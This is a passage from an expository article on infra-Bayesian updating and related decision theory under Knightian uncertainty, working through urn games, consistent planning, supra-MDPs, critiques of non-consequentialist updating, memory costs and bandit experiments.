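Hanany and Klibanoff can also satisfy a stronger condition, which requires the agent to remain indifferent between plans that tied for best. Suppose yellow pays 0 and the agent can bet on black, bet on red, or take 4/7 on both colours. The bet on black and the payment of 4/7 are each worth 1/3 in advance. If the agent plans to take the payment, every member of C supports the plan, so the basic rule allows the agent to condition them all, after which it values the bet on black at only 4/9. Under the stronger condition, the agent's new set can contain only the distribution that gives black probability 4/7, which is also the infra-Bayesian posterior in this game.

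### Planning around later choices

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules and the infra-Bayesian rule both adjust the agent's preferences after new information to agree with its earlier plan. Consistent planning instead adjusts the plan to fit the later preferences. In 1955–56 the economist Robert Strotz described an agent that chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) applies the idea to agents whose preferences reflect Knightian uncertainty.

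Suppose the agent is offered a safe option before the news, which pays 1/2 on black and red and the usual amount on yellow. If it declines, it learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. When yellow pays 1, the best plan is to wait and bet on red, which is worth 2/3. But a consistent planner that uses generalized Bayes knows it will bet on black after the news, so it values waiting at 7/12 and takes the safe option, which is worth 5/8. When yellow pays 0, the agent expects to follow its best plan, so it waits and bets on black.

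The next table shows what each type of agent does in this version of the games. All values are worst cases over C, including those for the agent that chooses using the larger rectangular set.

| Agent | Choice when yellow pays 0 | Value | Choice when yellow pays 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes without foresight | black | 1/3 | plans red, then bets on black | 7/12 |
| Rectangular set | safe option | 7/24 | safe option | 5/8 |
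| Consistent planning with generalized Bayes | black | 1/3 | safe option | 5/8 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | black | 1/3 | red | 2/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian | black | 1/3 | red | 2/3 |

By planning ahead, the agent recovers half of the 1/12 that it would otherwise lose when yellow pays 1, but only because the safe option is available. In the original game, the agent can only wait and bet, so a consistent planner knows that it will bet on black but cannot prevent this.

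Siniscalchi's main contribution is to derive consistent planning from preferences observable at the start. Earlier economists had usually described it as a game between several "selves" of one person. Siniscalchi's agent ranks whole decision problems. In the original game with yellow paying 1, it values a version with only the red bet at 2/3, a version with only the black bet at 7/12, and a version with both bets at 7/12. Since the agent prefers red alone to black alone, but adding red to black is worth nothing to it, an observer can infer that it expects to bet on black when it has the choice. The agent would pay up to 1/12 to have the black bet removed.

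This also explains why such an agent may refuse free information. If it refuses to hear whether the ball is yellow, it has to bet at once, which commits it to red. Siniscalchi argues that this refusal, which critics present as a paradox, makes sense once we consider preferences over decision problems and not just over payoffs.

Foresight works with any update rule. An agent that uses maximum-likelihood updating would bet on red after the news in both games. With foresight, it waits and bets on red when yellow pays 1, but takes the safe option when yellow pays 0, because waiting is worth only 1/4 in that game. Foresight makes the agent's plans agree with its actions, but its losses still depend on the update rule.

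### When the worst case can change at every step

Epstein and Schneider consider rectangular sets natural when the agent's uncertainty is about what happens next. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by one at each step, and the agent knows only a range for the probability of going up. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the agent holds a bet that pays 1 if the first two steps go in opposite directions. After the first step, it can exchange the bet for a guaranteed 0.45.

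If the probability of going up is unknown but the same at both steps, the bet is worth at least 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in advance, so the agent plans to keep it. After either first step, generalized Bayes gives the bet a worst-case value of 0.4, so the agent exchanges it. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the bet because it also considers how the bet would have done after the other first step. After a step up, the bet does worst if the probability of going up is 0.6, but with that probability it would have been more likely to win after a step down. Exchanging the bet only after a step up would lower the plan's worst-case value from 0.48 to 0.42.

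If the probability can instead change from one step to the next, the bet is worth 0.4 in advance too. The probability can be 0.6 after a step up and 0.4 after a step down, so the worst cases on the two branches can both hold. The agent plans from the start to take the 0.45, and generalized Bayes is consistent. The stored value then has no effect on the agent's choices.

Many models in reinforcement learning work this way. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A robust MDP replaces these probabilities with sets of distributions, typically allowing any member of the relevant set at each step. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines the infra-Bayesian version, a crisp supra-MDP, in the part titled *crisp supra decision processes*. "Crisp" means that credal sets represent the uncertainty, without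 stored values. The current state and action determine the credal set for the next state, but the distribution within it may depend on the whole history.

In Gelb's example, each year a conservation group can either protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers or leave it alone. With protection, the probability that the population dies out in a given year is 0.06. Without protection, the probability is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well the parts of the population are connected, which is hard to estimate and changes over time.

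Suppose the group plans for three years and gets a reward of 1 for each year with tigers, minus 0.1 if it protects them. It can plan by working backwards from the last year.

- In the last year, protection has no later benefit, so the group does nothing and gets 1.
- In the second year, protection is worth 0.9 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.84, and doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.80 in the worst case. The group protects the tigers.
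- In the first year, protection is worth 0.9 + 0.94 × 1.84, or about 2.63, and doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.84, or about 2.47. The group protects them again.

At each step the group needs only the current state and the values it has already calculated for the next year. Gelb points out that this procedure is efficient whenever one can efficiently find the worst distribution in each credal set. For problems with no last step, in which payoffs are discounted by a fixed factor per step, Appel and Kosoy prove that some best policy depends only on the current state. Their proof uses the fact that switching to the policy that is best for the current state never lowers the worst-case value. That is not true in Diffractor's coin game, where improving one branch can make the whole plan worse. In a supra-MDP, as for a Bayesian agent, the best choices on each branch together form the best plan.

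One can read a supra-MDP as a game against an opponent, called Nature or Murphy, who sees the state and the agent's action and then picks the worst distribution in the credal set. This opponent resembles the bookie in Grünwald and Halpern's analysis who chooses after the news, but here the rules of the model allow this.

Results for such games also apply to agents that begin without knowing the credal sets. If the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, an efficient algorithm by Tian and colleagues has total regret that grows as the two-thirds power of the number of restarts. Regret is the shortfall from the best value the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. Appel and Kosoy proved a bound that grows only as the square root, but whether an efficient algorithm can achieve that rate is an open problem.

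A supra-MDP can also serve as a simplified model of an ordinary MDP. If the agent merges several states into one, the new credal set contains the transition probabilities of all the merged states and every mixture of them. Merging a well-connected tiger population with a poorly connected one gives the range from 0.08 to 0.2. A policy guarantees at least as much reward in the detailed model as in the simplified one. But the simplified model allows the connectivity to change every year, so if the connectivity is constant, the guarantee may be lower than necessary.

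Treating the announcement as a first transition and the colour as a second turns the urn into a supra-MDP. The probability of "not yellow" is then between 7/12 and 3/4, and the probability of black after that announcement is between 4/9 and 4/7. Nature can choose the two probabilities separately, so this model gives the enlarged rectangular set, and the agent bets on black in both games. To keep the two probabilities linked, the state must include the number of red balls, which the agent cannot observe.

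Gelb proves that any hypothesis consisting of a set of environments is equivalent to a supra-MDP with a partly hidden state, which contains the true environment and the history so far. Nature chooses the environment once, at the start, and the agent does not see the choice. Working backwards from one observed situation to the next no longer gives the right answer, because the same hidden choice affects every branch. In the urn games, the agent again needs to know the payoff on yellow to decide which colour to bet on.

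## What the update gives up

Even after learning that the ball is not yellow, an infra-Bayesian agent needs to know what its bet would have paid if the ball had been yellow. Critics of such agents consider this irrational in itself, and most of the update rule's other drawbacks follow from it.

### Payoffs the agent can no longer receive

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes consequentialism as the assumption that a person evaluates an act only by its possible consequences. The infra-Bayesian agent meets this standard when it ranks whole plans, since it cares only about the payoff at the end of each history. It violates a stricter version, which also rules out considering payoffs on branches that did not happen. Peter Hammond, who defended the stricter version in 1988, showed that an agent that satisfies it and carries out its plans must maximise expected utility. Someone who finds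 both principles compelling therefore has an argument against worst-case choice under any update rule.

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued along these lines that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs. An infra-Bayesian agent that starts from its best plan is sensitive to sunk costs, but it is not averse to information, because free information never makes that plan worse.

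Suppose that yellow pays 0, but that before the draw the agent can pay a fee to make yellow pay 1. The fee comes off the agent's payoff whatever the colour. Paying the fee and then betting on red is worth 2/3 minus the fee, and betting on black without paying is worth 1/3, so the agent pays any fee below 1/3. If the fee is 0.3, the agent pays it and bets on red after hearing "not yellow". If the fee is 0.4, the agent keeps its money and bets on black. The agent's bet therefore depends on whether it paid, even though the fee gains it nothing when the ball is not yellow and a winning bet adds 1 to its payoff either way.

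The size of the fee affects the bet only by influencing whether the agent pays. The agent bets on red after a fee of 0.1 or 0.3, and would do the same if someone had given it the payoff on yellow for free, because its choice depends on the hedge it held.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein complained that agents like Hanany and Klibanoff's distort their beliefs to protect an earlier plan, and saw no independent reason for a rational agent to do this. Marciano Siniscalchi, whose agents plan around their own later choices, replied in *Two out of three ain't bad*. He argues that a theorist can have any two of three things: the full range of attitudes to Knightian uncertainty, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. A theorist who drops consequentialism has decided to let context shape later preferences, so he considers the complaint a matter of taste in models.

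Siniscalchi also accepts his opponents' test of rationality, which is whether the agent would be ashamed of its choices on reflection, but he applies it earlier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect an agent that notices a conflict between its plans and its later choices to give up its aversion to uncertainty. Siniscalchi lets the agent reconsider its preferences before the analysis begins. If they don't change, he thinks a theorist can demand only that they be transitive and never lead to a dominated choice.

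Siniscalchi's reply defends the coherence of such agents more than their appeal. He shares some of the critics' misgivings about giving up consequentialism, and his own theory keeps it. He is troubled that an agent can receive the same information in two decision trees and perceive a different amount of ambiguity in each. The infra-Bayesian agent does this in the urn games, where learning "not yellow" leaves it with one distribution or two a-measures, depending on what yellow would have paid.

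Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives the best-known defence of letting lost payoffs count. It considers agents whose preferences are not separable, meaning that what they want on one branch depends on the payoffs on others. Once such an agent has borne a risk, that risk still matters to its later choices, even if it did not materialise. In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is equally happy to give it to either child, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin picks her son. If she now ignored the past, she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat, and she would go on tossing for ever. Instead she gives her son the treat, because her daughter has already had her chance.

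The example is persuasive because the earlier toss made the outcome fair, and people still care about fairness afterwards. If the outcome is described as "the son gets the treat after a fair toss", the mother is an ordinary consequentialist. The urn agent cares only about its reward, so its outcomes could only be redescribed to include the payoff that yellow would have brought. A defender can say that the agent has already benefited from protection against an urn with few red balls. A critic can answer that this protection was for a gamble over three colours, and the agent now faces a gamble over two.

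Edward McClennen gave a more practical defence in a 1990 book. An agent that sticks to its plan does not have to pay anyone to restrict its later choices, as Siniscalchi's agent would when yellow pays 1. Hanany and Klibanoff place their own rules in the tradition of Machina and McClennen, who recognised that an agent can be consistent by letting its earlier choices influence its later ones.

But sticking to the plan is not better in every urn. If 30 balls are red, the plan to bet on red wins two times in three, while switching to black after the news would win three times in four. If 50 balls are red, switching wins only seven times in twelve. The resolute agent is better off only when judged by the worst case over C, calculated before the draw. McClennen's argument can therefore reassure an agent that already accepts this standard, but it is not a reason to keep accepting it after the news.

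### Beliefs that serve one plan

Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they want different things, even if they face the same bets for the same sums of money. People usually expect what an agent wants to have no effect on how it updates its beliefs.

Suppose a winning bet pays $100 and a yellow ball pays $40, and two agents both start with the set C. The first values money in proportion to the amount. The second is risk-averse and values money by its square root. On a scale where $0 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1, $40 is worth 0.4 to the first agent and about 0.63 to the second. Before the draw, the first agent values the plan to bet on black at 0.433 and the plan to bet on red at 0.417, so it plans to bet on black. The second agent values black at 0.491 and red at 0.514, so it plans to bet on red.

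After "not yellow", the only prizes left are $100 and nothing, and the agents agree about how much each is worth. They still bet differently, because the first agent values black at 0.51 and red at 0.49, while the second values black at 0.48 and red at 0.52. They disagree only because they assign different values to a $40 prize that neither can now receive. Two Bayesians with a common prior would agree on the value of each bet, because the value of the $40 would cancel.

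An agent therefore cannot safely pass its updated beliefs to another agent. If yellow would have paid the first agent 1, that agent gives red the higher probability. A second agent, for which yellow would have paid 0, might take this as information about the urn and bet on red. That bet would break the second agent's own plan and, as judged in advance, lower its payoff by 1/12.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein made a broader version of this complaint, that what the literature on Knightian uncertainty calls beliefs has little to do with beliefs as economists understand them. Siniscalchi accepts this description but does not see it as a flaw. In the tradition of Leonard Savage, who derived expected utility from axioms about choice, preferences come first, and probabilities and utilities are convenient ways to represent them. On this view, an updated belief only represents which options the agent now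 prefers, so one should not expect it to be independent of the agent's goals.

This reply suits infra-Bayesianism quite well. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy said she found it more elegant to treat an infradistribution as a function that assigns an expected value to each payoff than as a set of a-measures. Seen this way, h assigns values to payoffs and does not express an opinion about balls. But if we accept the reply, someone who wants to know how likely the ball is to be black, for some purpose other than the agent's own bets, cannot find out from h.

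An agent that wants to help another can still share the set C and the news, since neither depends on anyone's payoffs. The other agent can then run the update with its own off-branch payoff. The first agent must also rerun the update from C if its goals change after the news, or if it discovers that it was wrong about what yellow would have paid. Each of these updates needs the original weights on yellow. For each member of the set, the update replaces those weights with a single number b, the weights' contribution to one plan. This saves memory but makes the updated belief useless for other plans.

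### What the agent has to remember

Kosoy pointed out to Filan that an agent with an ordinary credal set does not need to update if it chooses its whole policy in advance and follows it. Updating is therefore useful only if it is easier than writing out the whole policy.

Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions after each one. A complete plan has 2,046 entries, one for every sequence of results the agent might see along the way. An agent that updates doesn't have to store this list. At each stage it needs only the measures on what can still happen and one number b for each measure, however long the history is.

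Calculating b is harder than storing it. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, and the first observation rules out half of them. To update, the agent must know what its plan would have earned on those 512 sequences under every member of its set. The second observation rules out 256 more. By the end, the agent has evaluated its plan on all 1,023 sequences that did not happen. It must also know its own policy on those sequences, an assumption Kosoy and Appel treat as an idealization.

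If the problem has enough structure, the agent can avoid most of this work. Aryal and colleagues apply their program to bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown chances of paying out. If the rounds are independent, their order does not matter, so the program stores only how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often that arm has paid out. For twenty pulls of one arm, there are only 21 possible payout counts, compared with over a million possible sequences of results.

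The agent may also have to track an enormous number of members, though never more than it starts with, because the update creates no new corners. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and may change from toss to toss depending on earlier results. Each corner of the credal set then sets the chance to 0.4 or 0.6 separately after every possible sequence of earlier tosses. There are 2 corners for one toss, 8 for two tosses, 128 for three, 32,768 for four, and more than two billion for five.

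In this case the set is rectangular, so the agent can plan backwards one step at a time without storing the corners. It can therefore forget the past, even though this is the coin whose corners would take the most memory to store.

If the chance of heads is unknown but stays the same, the agent does need the stored values. For two or more tosses, each chance between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a separate corner of the set, so the exact set has infinitely many corners. A program has to approximate the set with a grid of chances. With twenty grid points, it would store twenty weights and twenty values of b, and the grid would limit its accuracy.

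In many problems, Nature makes some choices anew at each step and others only once, and the agent sees only part of the state. Such problems can be very hard to solve, but the update is not always the cause. Kosoy notes that planning with a partly hidden state is already PSPACE-hard for an agent with a single distribution, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient general method. She regards this difficulty as separate from the ones infra-Bayesianism addresses.

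Predictors also add to the agent's computation, because when the environment responds to the agent's policy, a belief function assigns a set to every way the agent might continue. If three observations remain, each with two possible values, and the agent chooses between two actions after each, there are 16,384 continuations. Aryal and colleagues limit this computation by having the agent choose from a finite list of candidate policies, which it re-evaluates at every step. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so its observations don't change its measures. The experiment tests how the agent ranks policies and does not involve updating.

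### When the later self knows better

The values in b come from the agent's initial beliefs, so an error in the original set persists through every update. One reader of the 2020 posts thought that in Diffractor's coin game, the later self's indifference after heads might just as well show that the earlier preference was mistaken.

Kosoy and Appel's reply, that a Bayesian's later beliefs also depend on a subjective prior, answers only part of the reader's objection. A Bayesian's earlier self passes on probabilities for what can still happen, but an infra-Bayesian's also passes on the hedges it had arranged on other branches, which the reader objected to.

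Kosoy does make an exception for a later self that has reasoned better. Her example is Turing reinforcement learning, in which an agent can run computations as experiments and learn from their results. These results can change the agent's beliefs about the outside world without any new observation of it, which the usual rule does not allow. Radical probabilism, a term from Richard Jeffrey, is the view that such changes can be rational. Kosoy adds that the changes must not be predictably biased, since an agent that could predict the direction of a change would already have made it. If the agent treats the results of computations as observations, the usual rule applies again.

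Under Knightian uncertainty, treating the result of a calculation as an observation may not give the later self much influence. Suppose someone filled the urn using a published formula that takes too long to work out before the draw. Yellow pays 1, so the agent plans to bet on red. It hears "not yellow", then finishes the calculation and learns that 36 balls are red. Black is now the better bet, since 40 are black.

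Judged from the start, always betting on red is worth 2/3 whatever the calculation shows. The plan "black if the answer is 36, otherwise red" is worth 0.7 if the answer is 36 and 2/3 otherwise. Its worst case is also 2/3, so the two plans tie. Even a plan that bets on the more common colour after every possible answer has a worst case of only 2/3, because the answer might be 40 or more. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore allows the agent to use its calculation but gives it no reason to.

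The agent could avoid this by breaking ties in favour of plans that do better for some answers and worse for none. It would also have a reason to switch if it had assigned a prior probability to each possible answer, because the plan that uses the calculation would then be better on average. Its earlier self would approve of the switch.

Kosoy also argues that an agent should not always follow the policy it chose earlier. In some problems with perfect predictors, the best policy includes a choice to make after an observation that the agent's hypothesis rules out. A fully updateless agent would follow the policy even if it made that observation. Kosoy objects that learning requires the agent to discard the hypothesis in that case and act on the others it has.

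Kosoy sees a tension between updating and reflective consistency, the property that an agent endorses its own future choices. Scott Garrabrant, another agent theorist, thinks reflective consistency is important enough to give up Bayesian updating for it. Kosoy would give up updating only in part. For problems that are not pseudocausal, where a false prediction can hurt the agent with no chance of being shown false, she would give up reflective consistency instead. She thinks it is probably impossible to learn to solve such problems, though she has not proved this and calls her position debatable. A critic in the same exchange expected more of learning agents and was not persuaded.

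### Learning without the update

The update has these drawbacks, and infra-Bayesian learning theory has so far made little use of it. One reader summarised the theory by saying that Kosoy and Appel had to generalise credal sets to get a good update rule, and that this was necessary for their guarantees about worlds too complex to compute. Kosoy doubted that it was necessary. She replied that a good update rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice, and that she had only recently begun to work on those.

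She was also unsure how general an agent's beliefs need to be. Her early results on learning pointed towards affine sets, a narrower class than credal sets. An affine set contains every distribution that satisfies certain linear equations. For example, the distributions that give black probability 1/3 form an affine set, which allows anything from 0 to 80 red balls. The set C is not affine because it also limits the number of red balls to between 30 and 50.

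*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* develops this line of work with hypotheses that assign credal sets to the arms. Its algorithm, IUCB, is one of the upper confidence bound algorithms, which keep every hypothesis that the data have not refuted, act on the most favourable one, and drop it if the results fall outside what it allows. For bandits with affine sets, Kosoy reported that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, and only logarithmically if there is a suitable gap between the best arm and the rest. The algorithm learns from what it observes but does not need off-branch payoffs. In each round Nature can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, whatever it picked before, so other branches do not affect which arm is best.

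*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which Kosoy and Appel announced online in April 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", covers a wider range of problems. Each hypothesis links every possible decision to a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and Nature may choose from the set in response to everything that has happened so far. A decision can be a single action or a policy for a whole episode. When it is a policy, the agent chooses it before the episode begins, carries it out, and then uses the results to revise its view of the hypotheses. Because the agent doesn't change its plan during an episode, it doesn't need a dynamically consistent update. It decides its policy in advance, the alternative Kosoy had described to Filan, and does so again for each episode.

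The agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 does perform the update with a-measures and stored values. They ran it on four kinds of problem, and in three of them the stored values played no role. In the first, the agent had a single a-measure and made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts. The second was Newcomb's problem, where there was nothing to learn. In the third, each of two arms had a chance of paying that could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, however often the first one paid, because past results did not help predict the next round.

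Stored values could matter in the fourth problem, which Aryal and colleagues call the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The world stays safe or risky for the whole run, so the agent's set is not rectangular. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected payoff.

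| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In the safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. In those worlds, choosing the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret per round and no agent's reported regret exceeds 40, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 means that it almost never used the better arm. A Bayesian that explored by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior did hardly any better in the risky worlds than the Bayesian with the wrong prior, with a median regret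 of 595.2.

These results measure what an agent gains and loses by judging options by their worst case. They do not isolate the effect of the update rule, because the experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesian agents. Finding out whether the stored values changed any choice would require comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with a second worst-case agent that conditions each member of its set by Bayes' rule.

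Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The square-root bounds of 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable, because they apply to the shortfall from the best value an agent could guarantee, while Aryal and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best policy for the true world. Their program also handles only finite outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems in which the agent's actions do not change its situation. They leave multi-step decisions, in which an agent could abandon its plan, to future work.
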